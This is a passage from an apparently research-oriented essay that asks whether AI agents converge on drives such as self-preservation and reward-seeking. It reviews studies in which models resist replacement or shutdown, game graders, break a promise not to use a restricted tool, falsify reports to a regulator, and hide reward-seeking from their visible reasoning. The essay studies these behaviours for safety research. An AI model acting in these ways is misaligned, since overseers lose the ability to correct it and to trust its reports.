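| 4B, instruction-tuned | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B, pretrained only | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B, instruction-tuned | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B, reasoning | 73.24% | 4.23% |

The fall from 81.69% to 2.82% is too large to result from how the answers were scored. The percentages fit a total of 71 answers, so the number probably fell from 58 to 2. Differences between the two model sizes are much less informative, since 4.23% would be only one answer more than 2.82%.

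But the test had no neutral condition, so it doesn't show how often the models would behave this way by default. It shows that they can propose such behaviour when a prompt encourages it and that they mostly comply when a prompt forbids it. The models with only pretraining changed least, so much of the sensitivity to prompts appears to come from instruction tuning. Refusals also account for some of the drop, since the larger instruction-tuned model refused 19.72% of requests with the forbidding addition and 12.68% with the encouraging one.

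### Self-preservation when models change roles

A model may have learned to deny wanting to survive, so asking it directly is a poor test. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether a model's recommendations were consistent. They told a model it was software already in use and that a slightly better replacement was available, gave it both systems' test scores, and asked whether to switch. They then gave it the same scores but told it it was the replacement. A model that considers only the evidence should make the same recommendation both times.

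The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system, and switching when it is the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and it exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. The rate was not clearly related to capability. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.2 between the rate and scores on a test of graduate-level science.

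Models with a high rate often justified keeping themselves by citing switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when cast as the replacement. The bias was greatest when the new system was only slightly better. It persisted when the researchers described the old system as a security risk, and the six models they tested that way had rates of 31% to 78%.

These results could reflect loyalty to an assigned role more than a drive to survive. A model that always argues for its assigned side would score 100%. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues had the models judge the same systems as outsiders. The models' decisions as outsiders generally agreed with their decisions as the replacement, but agreed less with their decisions when defending their own position, especially among the most biased models. This suggests that the bias is specific to being replaced,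 though the researchers could test this further by asking a model to represent the maker of the old system. A similar bias in that role would suggest that the model was arguing for its assigned side, because its own survival would not be at stake.

A low rate is also ambiguous. In a version of the test that used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with worse scores, so it may have been consistent because it deferred to nearly all of them.

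Migliarini and colleagues then added single sentences to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights.

| Added to the prompt | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's benefit before your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
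| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate without any addition varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points, so only the last change in its column is clearly large. The instruction-tuned version still had a rate of 32.1% when told to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as self-preservation competing with instructions, but the model could also be failing to follow instructions reliably. Testing a comparable instruction unrelated to survival would help distinguish these explanations.

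More reasoning generally reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the rate fell from 69.8% with low reasoning effort to 37.9% with high effort. If agents arrived at self-preservation by reasoning about how to achieve their goals, more reasoning should have increased the bias. But reasoning also helps models recognise tests, and they may hide their preference when they do.

The theory also predicts the basic result less directly than it seems to. A system whose goal was to benefit the company should usually recommend a replacement that would serve that goal better. Keeping itself in place would be instrumentally rational only if it had some other goal, and the test does not identify one.

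### The dispute over shutdown experiments

Experiments with simulated work provide more direct evidence than recommendations do. Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations but disputes what follows from this, focusing on a study of 13 models by Schlatter and colleagues.

In that study, the most capable models often resisted shutdown when nobody had told them to allow it. Clear instructions to allow it greatly reduced resistance in most of them, but one model still resisted often under several versions of the instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that further clarifying the instructions eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. They suspected that the models had been trying to resolve conflicting instructions, in which case the resistance would be weak evidence of a desire to continue operating.

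Thorstad adds that the tests used a single kind of task in which continuing did no serious harm, and that much of the remaining resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to conclude that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, the claim Thorstad is examining. For the question of convergence, the low stakes matter less than the ambiguous instructions, because an instrumental drive should appear in ordinary tasks too. A model that continues because it thinks its user wants the task finished is following instructions, even if it has misunderstood them.

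*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and would generalise beyond the experiment. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the direction and quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

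The rating rests on only two of the 19 studies. Both found signs of self-preservation, but both received cautious ratings on all three criteria. One put 16 models in artificial crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. The other mainly tested one family of models, and the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the models' values. Uuk and colleagues concluded that the evidence cannot distinguish an instrumental drive from role-playing, instruction-following or other behaviour triggered by the scenario.

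The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the latest systems. The reviewers also favoured influential studies, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because striking positive results tend to attract more attention than negative ones. The artificial settings could bias the results in either direction, since a crisis may provoke unusual behaviour while a model that recognises a test may suppress it.

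### Whether a drive that prompts can switch off is convergent

An instrumental drive is supposed to depend on the agent's goal, so the theory is not refuted if the drive disappears when the prompt changes. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant from the ground but drops it when asked, because the request changes what the dog prefers overall. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may want to continue working until someone asks it to stop. The request also gives the agent a reason to think continuing would do harm.

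This defence narrows the predicted convergence. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals, but developers train models to do what people ask. If that one goal is enough to remove the drive, the thesis may have little bearing on the systems companies build. How relevant it is depends on how reliably those systems have the goal, and the instruction-tuned Qwen model's remaining rate of 32.1% suggests that a prompt does not always give a model that goal.

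Prompts that forbid resistance can't show why an agent resists shutdown, because they change both the goal and the permitted means. A better experiment would give agents many tasks without mentioning survival. In half of the tasks, shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing. In the other half, it would help complete the task, for example by freeing computing power that another program needed. An agent with an instrumental drive should resist only when shutdown would prevent its task from being completed. An agent that values survival for its own sake should resist in both cases, and one playing a role should respond mainly to how the prompt describes that role.

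The existing results look most like role-playing. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, changing the role often reversed the recommendation, even though the evidence and the company's interests stayed the same. Rates also varied greatly between models and did not rise with capability. On this evidence, self-preservation in current language models is a common response to certain prompts rather than a convergent drive.

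That is only mild evidence against the agent version as a forecast, because most of the models tested had training that encourages compliance. Qwen models with only pretraining avoid that problem, but they may not pursue goals consistently enough to test the theory. A fairer test needs systems with goals that a sentence in a prompt cannot replace. Reinforcement learning might produce such goals, most obviously through reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. High error-incoherence, by contrast, would suggest that a system has no stable goal from which instrumental drives could arise.

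## Testing whether reinforcement learning makes agents pursue reward consistently

Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks that have little in common. One grader may check whether a program passes its tests, and another whether a mathematical answer is correct. A habit that earns reward on one task is often useless on the next, but an agent can earn reward on nearly all of them by working out what the grader checks for and producing it. This makes reward-seeking a good candidate for convergence among separately trained agents. It might also be more stable than self-preservation, which a sentence in the prompt can often remove.

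*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay on how training selects patterns of reasoning, argues that reward-seeking is always advantageous if the model is intelligent enough, can infer what earns reward, and is not penalised for the extra reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may also favour reward-seeking because it is a single goal that applies in every context, and training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations.

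A model can earn high reward without seeking it. In principle, it could memorise a good action for every training task without any concept of reward. It could also learn to cheat out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip, which is reward hacking but requires no belief about the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it thinks the grader wants good behaviour, so researchers can't identify one from its behaviour in training alone.

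### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it relies on habits specific to the task. The average reward is then

p·x + (1 − p)·y

where p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, x is the average reward on those attempts and y is the average reward on the others. The difference x − y is the skill gap. Training can change all three quantities, and the model gets better at whichever approach it practises more.

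A small case shows how the outcome depends on the number of tasks. Suppose that training follows the gradient of average reward and that p, x and y all lie between 0 and 1. It is easiest to track their log-odds, such as log[p/(1 − p)], which rise at these rates:

- Reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(x − y)
- Skill at reward-seeking: p·x(1 − x)
- Task-specific skill: (1 − p)·y(1 − y)

In this example, reward-seeking initially occurs in 1% of attempts and earns a reward of 0.6, while habits earn 0.3. In the last column of the table, the model trains on 100 such tasks at once. Reward-seeking and the skill of doing it transfer fully between tasks, but habits do not transfer.

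| Initial rate of increase | One task | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Skill at reward-seeking | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Task-specific skill | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With one task, habits improve about 70 times as fast as reward-seeking spreads, so they soon earn as much reward as reward-seeking does, and reward-seeking remains rare. With 100 tasks, every task strengthens the same tendency to seek reward. Reward-seeking then spreads faster from the start, gets more practice as it spreads, and becomes dominant before the habits catch up.

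The initial rate for reward-seeking depends almost entirely on its initial probability, p, multiplied by the number of tasks. If reward-seeking began in one attempt in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would need roughly ten times as many tasks to start at the same rate. *Physics of RL* calls the number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins out over habits the critical diversity. In simulations, critical diversity rose steadily as the initial probability fell, and the relationship was nearly linear when both were on logarithmic scales. The pattern held when tasks differed and transfer between them depended on their similarity. It required reward-seeking to earn more on average than habits and to transfer at least as well.

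The result depends mainly on those two requirements, and nobody knows how often real training meets them. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker do that task. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that this is unrealistic and notes that dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to prevail. A reader of the essay countered that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill to get anything done, training may just develop the skill and avoid the extra reasoning about reward.

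The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers between tasks but is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favour anything that transfers, including careful reasoning and honest problem-solving. A finding that varied training produces general strategies would support the training version of the optimisation framing, but it would not show that agents converge on reward as a goal.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that had been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies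 that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even when the amount of compute stays fixed.

Holding the amount of computing fixed matters because adding tasks usually adds training too. In the small case above, spreading a fixed amount of training over 100 tasks would give each habit a hundredth of it, while reward-seeking would still benefit from all of it.

### How unrewarded traits spread

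A trait can also spread because it tends to occur in the same answers as something that earns reward. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes and selected them only for tameness, yet within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the equation biologists use for such cases, the Price equation, also describes reinforcement learning:

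ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over the model's answers. The weight ω is the probability of an answer after a training update divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the answers that training makes more likely tend to show the trait more strongly. The last term covers changes in s for a given answer, and is zero for any trait that researchers can judge from the answer alone.

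Suppose a model answers multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user, and the grader rewards only correct answers. One update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and the probability of every wrong answer by 0.8. The trait is choosing the option in the hint.

| Answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, matches the hint | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
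| Correct, differs from the hint | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, matches the hint | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, differs from the hint | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of answers that match the hint rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The equation gives the same increase. The average of ω times s is 0.44, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.40, so the covariance is 0.44 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04. Matching the hint becomes more common even though the grader ignores hints. If matching answers had been right only half the time, like the answers as a whole, the covariance would have been zero.

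Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They varied how often the hints in training were right, then measured whether wrong hints changed the trained model's answers. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. The total change calculated with the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition.

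In this experiment, however, following hints itself earned reward, because a model that copies a hint that is right 75% of the time will score 75% without doing any arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues isolated the effect of correlation better in a separate simulation. They gave each possible answer a hidden quality that alone determined its reward, and a trait that could be either more common or less common among good answers. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative.

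The Price equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever training does. The experiments mainly show that researchers can estimate its terms well from samples. The equation attributes a change between two checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) to its sources, but Soubki and colleagues stress that it doesn't forecast the rest of the run. They also tracked 15 internal features of another small model as it learned to solve word problems. The features' initial correlation with reward generally indicated whether they would strengthen or weaken. But the changes levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving, so a trait that begins to spread may not take over.

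The covariance depends on what a model already does, which matters for convergence because two companies could use the same grader and amplify different traits if their models started with different habits. Training can't amplify a trait that never appears. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* examines this dependence on the starting model, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same dependence, since reward-seeking grows slowly when p is small.

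### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

To identify a reward-seeker, researchers have to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users or developers want. They can state this conflict in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

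Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed before testing them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain feature and another party that wants the opposite. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

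grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it) − (rate when the other party wants it)

With a single copy, a change in behaviour would be ambiguous, because a model that learned that graders like a certain style might infer that users like it too, or might use it because the documents mentioned it so often. Using two copies with opposed preferences means the model has to favour one party's preference over the other's.

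Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap on a question of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that that model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

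Højmark and colleagues applied the method mainly to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They began with morally insignificant matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described.

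In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish the task without it. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. In the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

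| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain a difference that large between the gaps. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

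The documents did more than change the model's beliefs about the grader. At the early checkpoint, the model broke its promise less often after reading either set than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is because all the documents drew attention to honesty. At the late checkpoint, the model that believed the grader rewarded completion stayed close to its original rate, so the large gap there comes mostly from the other model becoming more honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. The result is still worrying, because this honesty could disappear if the model came to believe that nobody was grading it.

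The method also detects reward-seeking that models do not mention in their reasoning. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions directed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, but openly reasoned about graders in only 30–32%. In one example of open reasoning, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

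### What one training run shows about other developers

Checkpoints from one run share the same architecture and pretraining, so neither can explain why reward-seeking grew. But the checkpoints are stages of a single system, so adding more of them would not add independent models. The growth could come from reinforcement learning in general or from something peculiar to this run, such as graders that were easy to exploit. The model also had no safety training, so it may behave differently from the models that companies release.

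Evidence from other developers is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to meet its criteria, so this figure doesn't measure reward-seeking.

In another Anthropic experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on many kinds of graded task. Yet it refused to help with a terrorist plot and was no worse than the ordinary model on tests that did not involve hacking or grading. It would do such harmful things only when the researchers said that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Reward-seeking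 would produce this pattern, but a general loss of scruples would not. Because the researchers chose environments that encouraged cheating, the experiment shows that a second developer's model can become a reward-seeker, but not that ordinary training produces reward-seekers.

Models from different developers may also resemble each other because they learned from similar pretraining text. That text contains many discussions of tests, graders and cheating, so the models may start with similar ideas about them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed models' internal features only slightly and gradually, mostly in late layers that deal with formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the improvement from training. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model has already learned, reward-seeking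 in several companies' models could come partly from the web text they have in common. The paper notes that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning works this way, since some find that long training extends what models can do.

Which traits carry over to other tasks also depends on what developers reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, and training on health conversations alone improved results outside health. The pressure towards transferable traits can therefore favour honesty as well as reward-seeking. A reward-seeker would also score well on many of these tests if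 it predicted that graders would favour honesty, so Højmark and colleagues' method would be a useful check on OpenAI's result.

Even if every developer's models tended to seek reward, their goals would remain partly unknown. Redwood Research describes three kinds of motivation that could earn about the same reward in training. One is to seek reward or something close to it. Another is scheming, in which a model earns reward only to gain influence for some long-term aim. The last is a patchwork of narrower motives that happens to work well. A model with the first kind of motivation might care about the reward for a whole task, the reinforcement of its current action, or being the model that developers deploy, even at the expense of reward.

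When a grader gives one score at the end of a task, as is common for language models, caring about the task's reward and caring about the current action's reinforcement lead to the same behaviour, so training can't select between them based on results alone. The grader gap doesn't distinguish them either, because its definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means. Agents could therefore converge on pleasing graders during training but behave differently when graders have no influence over them.

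To test for convergence across developers, researchers would need to apply the same method to checkpoints from several companies' runs, with different base models and training tasks. They should also vary the number of tasks within a run, since both the toy model and van der Weij and colleagues' framework predict that variety matters. The o3 result is more likely if reinforcement learning pushes agents towards a common goal than if it leaves each with unrelated habits, but it is a single case, so it supports the agent version only modestly.

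### Measuring how consistent a model's errors are

An agent that consistently pursues reward, or any other goal, should make consistent errors whenever the goal leads it astray. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models do. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

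Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0. A model whose average behaviour is right, so that all its error comes from variance, has an error-incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For most multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the decomposition, and two other versions gave similar results. For software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

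In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions that took models longer. This could reflect difficulty, since harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were substantially less consistent, though the two groups were similarly accurate. The software tasks showed the same pattern when length was measured by the number of actions.

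Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign that a model has already gone wrong, rather than the cause of its inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues also reduced incoherence by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, which lowered variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo a step and try again.

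Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The networks seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

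Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several features of their measure weaken that conclusion.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.40 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, error-incoherence doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, even though variance has halved. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes with probability q has an error of 1 − q, a bias² of (1 − q)² and a variance of q(1 − q), and dividing the variance by the error gives q. If the model's pass rate improves from 20% to 80%, its error-incoherence quadruples.

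This arithmetic may have contributed to the trend with size on hard questions, where accuracy rose fastest. It can't explain why errors on easy questions became more consistent as accuracy rose. It also can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, because their accuracy hardly differed. The finding about length is therefore stronger than the finding about size.

A more basic problem is that inconsistent results don't imply an inconsistent goal. A weak chess player may lose every game through a different blunder while always wanting to win. Consistent errors don't imply a goal either, since a model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it without pursuing anything. Most of the tasks had known correct answers, which the decomposition requires, so they tested competence more than motivation. The safety questions were more relevant to the dispute about drives. When asked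 a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could develop over time optimise a fixed objective. But systems that multiply correctly are also a tiny fraction of possible systems, and training can find them. The rarity of a behaviour among possible systems is therefore weak evidence about how often training will produce it. Arguments about what "most reward functions" favour have the same weakness.

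### How reward-seeking and inconsistent errors can both grow

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. The grader gap measures whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about reward. Error-incoherence measures how much a model's attempts vary around their average, as a share of their distance from a chosen target. A model can aim more reliably at the grader's approval while its attempts remain erratic.

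Error-incoherence depends heavily on the choice of target. The late o3 checkpoint that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time. If keeping the promise is the target, the model's error is 0.87. Treating all its attempts as repeats of one situation gives a bias² of about 0.76 and a variance of 0.11, so error-incoherence is only 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.60 for the early checkpoint, which broke its promise 40% of the time, so by the developers' standard the model's failures became more consistent during training.

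If the target is instead completing the task, the late checkpoint's error is only 0.13 and its error-incoherence is 0.87. The same behaviour is an occasional lapse by the grader's standard, even though it is a consistent failure by the developers' standard.

*The Hot Mess of AI* gives little reason to doubt that errors from a faulty training objective could be consistent. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what developers intended. They believe their tasks had no serious mismatch of the second kind. Where there is one, they worry that it would become the main source of error as models improve, because better training reduces the other sources but doesn't correct the objective. An agent that seeks reward from a faulty grader is an example. In their abstract, they call for more work on reward hacking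 and badly specified goals.

The length of the task may also matter. Deciding whether to break a promise is a single choice, but Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter in long sequences of reasoning and action. An agent might side with the grader at each choice and still produce unpredictable results after a hundred choices, because small mistakes accumulate. It might also lose track of the grader along the way, which would be a more serious problem for the agent version of the optimisation framing.

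Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by combining the two methods. They would teach copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, give them tasks of increasing length and repeat each task many times. If the gap between the copies' behavior stayed large on long tasks while results varied more between repeats, the model would have a stable aim but carry it out poorly. If the gap shrank as tasks grew longer, the model would be seeking reward only in isolated decisions, too briefly to support the sustained pursuit of resources or survival that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

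## Extending findings about present models to later generations

The word "convergence" can make evidence from existing models seem to reveal more about later ones than it does. Models of one generation can resemble each other even if successive generations are not approaching a form that later models would keep. Most mobile phones sold in 2005 looked alike, and so did most of those sold in 2015, but the two generations looked quite different. The argument against open-ended framings depends on whether successive generations are approaching a lasting form, while nearly all the studies of resemblance address whether models within a generation are alike.

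### A uniform generation that keeps moving

Suppose that several companies each release a model in every generation, and that each model's form is a point in a space with many dimensions. The average squared distance between two models of the same generation is 0.05, and their similarity score is 1/(1 + squared distance). From one generation to the next, the centre of the group moves in one of three ways:

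- Settling: each step goes in a random direction. The first has a squared length of 1, and each later one has half the squared length of the step before.
- Wandering: each step goes in a random direction and has a squared length of 1.
- Marching: each step has a squared length of 1 and goes in the same direction as the last.

| Models compared | Settling | Wandering | Marching |
|---|---|---|---|
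| Same generation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Generations 1 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Generations 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Generations 3 and 4 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Generations 1 and 4 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A researcher who compares only models of the same generation gets 0.95 every time and can't tell whether the form they share is settling, changing without a consistent direction, or moving steadily in one direction. If that figure had risen from 0.80 to 0.95 over the four generations, the models would count as converging, but all three possibilities would remain open.

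The novelty and learnability conditions of Hughes and colleagues apply to this example if the centre of each generation is the artifact and the squared distance between forecast and outcome is the error. In the wandering series, the best forecast is that the form will stay where it is. The average error for a generation n steps ahead is then n, so later generations are always harder to predict, which satisfies novelty. Each extra generation the observer sees lowers the average error for any given later generation by 1, which satisfies learnability. The series is therefore open-ended even though every generation is uniform.

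The marching series fails the novelty condition because an observer who has seen two generations can predict all the later ones. Large changes between generations are therefore evidence of open-endedness only if they are also hard to predict.

The definition's novelty condition is too weak to exclude the settling series, which is approaching a fixed point. An observer who has seen four generations has an average error of 0.125 for the fifth, 0.188 for the sixth and 0.219 for the seventh. The error keeps rising but never reaches 0.25, and the series passes because the condition sets no minimum increase. Forecasters could fix this by also requiring the error to exceed a threshold that they name in advance.

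Few results help to choose between these cases. Patel and colleagues compared each model only with others released at about the same time, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models had stopped growing more similar to one vision model, but a form can keep changing while staying equally similar to that model. A direct test would compare saved models from many generations on the same items and check how well the earlier ones predict the later ones.

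### Two studies of change across generations

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers share models and adapt one another's. They found that models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If each adaptation had changed the parent at random, these siblings would have differed more from each other than from the parent, because two separate sets of changes would lie between them. Developers must therefore have tended to make the same kinds of change, so models changed from one generation to the next but in similar ways.

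The changes seemed to follow consistent directions. Laufer and colleagues could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of licence changes went the same way along the ranking, and the languages that models supported drifted towards English. However, the study measured developers' descriptions of their models, not the models' behaviour. Some of the resemblance may come from shared software that fills in these descriptions, since about 30% of adapted models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

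In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of convergence in one experiment. They used Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model repeatedly modified warriors, and the researchers selected a champion for its performance against the champions of earlier rounds, so the target kept changing, as in an evolutionary arms race. They ran this process 96 times from different starting warriors and described each champion's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors.

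As the rounds went on, champions from different runs came to behave more alike, though their source code did not become more similar. Behaviour within each run also changed more slowly. This slowdown was partly built into the experiment, because each new champion made up a smaller share of the growing list of opponents. The resemblance between runs was largely unexpected.

That resemblance is modest evidence against the claim that separate open-ended runs go in different directions. It was weak, appeared only in averages over many runs, and would take an exponential number of rounds to become complete if the fitted trend continued. The champions also got better at beating the human-written warriors, and two programs that beat nearly every opponent will have similar scores however they do it, just as two accurate models agree on most test questions. Comparing equally strong champions from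 early and late rounds would remove this effect.

All the runs also used the same language model, which could gradually have erased the differences between their starting points. But the code itself did not become more alike, as it should have if the model had been pushing every run towards the same program.

### Repeated solutions in evolution

Biologists have studied these questions for longer than AI researchers have. Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* distinguishes two ideas in Gould's notion of contingency. One is that unpredictable events can open or close evolutionary paths, and the other is that a path may be available only because of earlier steps.

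Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argued that similar solutions recur at every scale from molecules to social systems, and so rejected the view that evolution is open-ended and has no predictable outcomes. Eyes are the standard example. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that at least 49 animal lineages independently evolved light-detecting organs. Camera eyes, which have a single lens like human eyes, evolved at least five times.

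Supporters of the two views disagree about an experiment with 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. After more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate, apparently through a lucky series of mutations. The experimenters took this as evidence that accidents of history can have lasting effects. Conway Morris replied that most other microorganisms can already use citrate, and that *E. coli* in nature can acquire the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. He thought the contingency was real but "of only parochial relevance".

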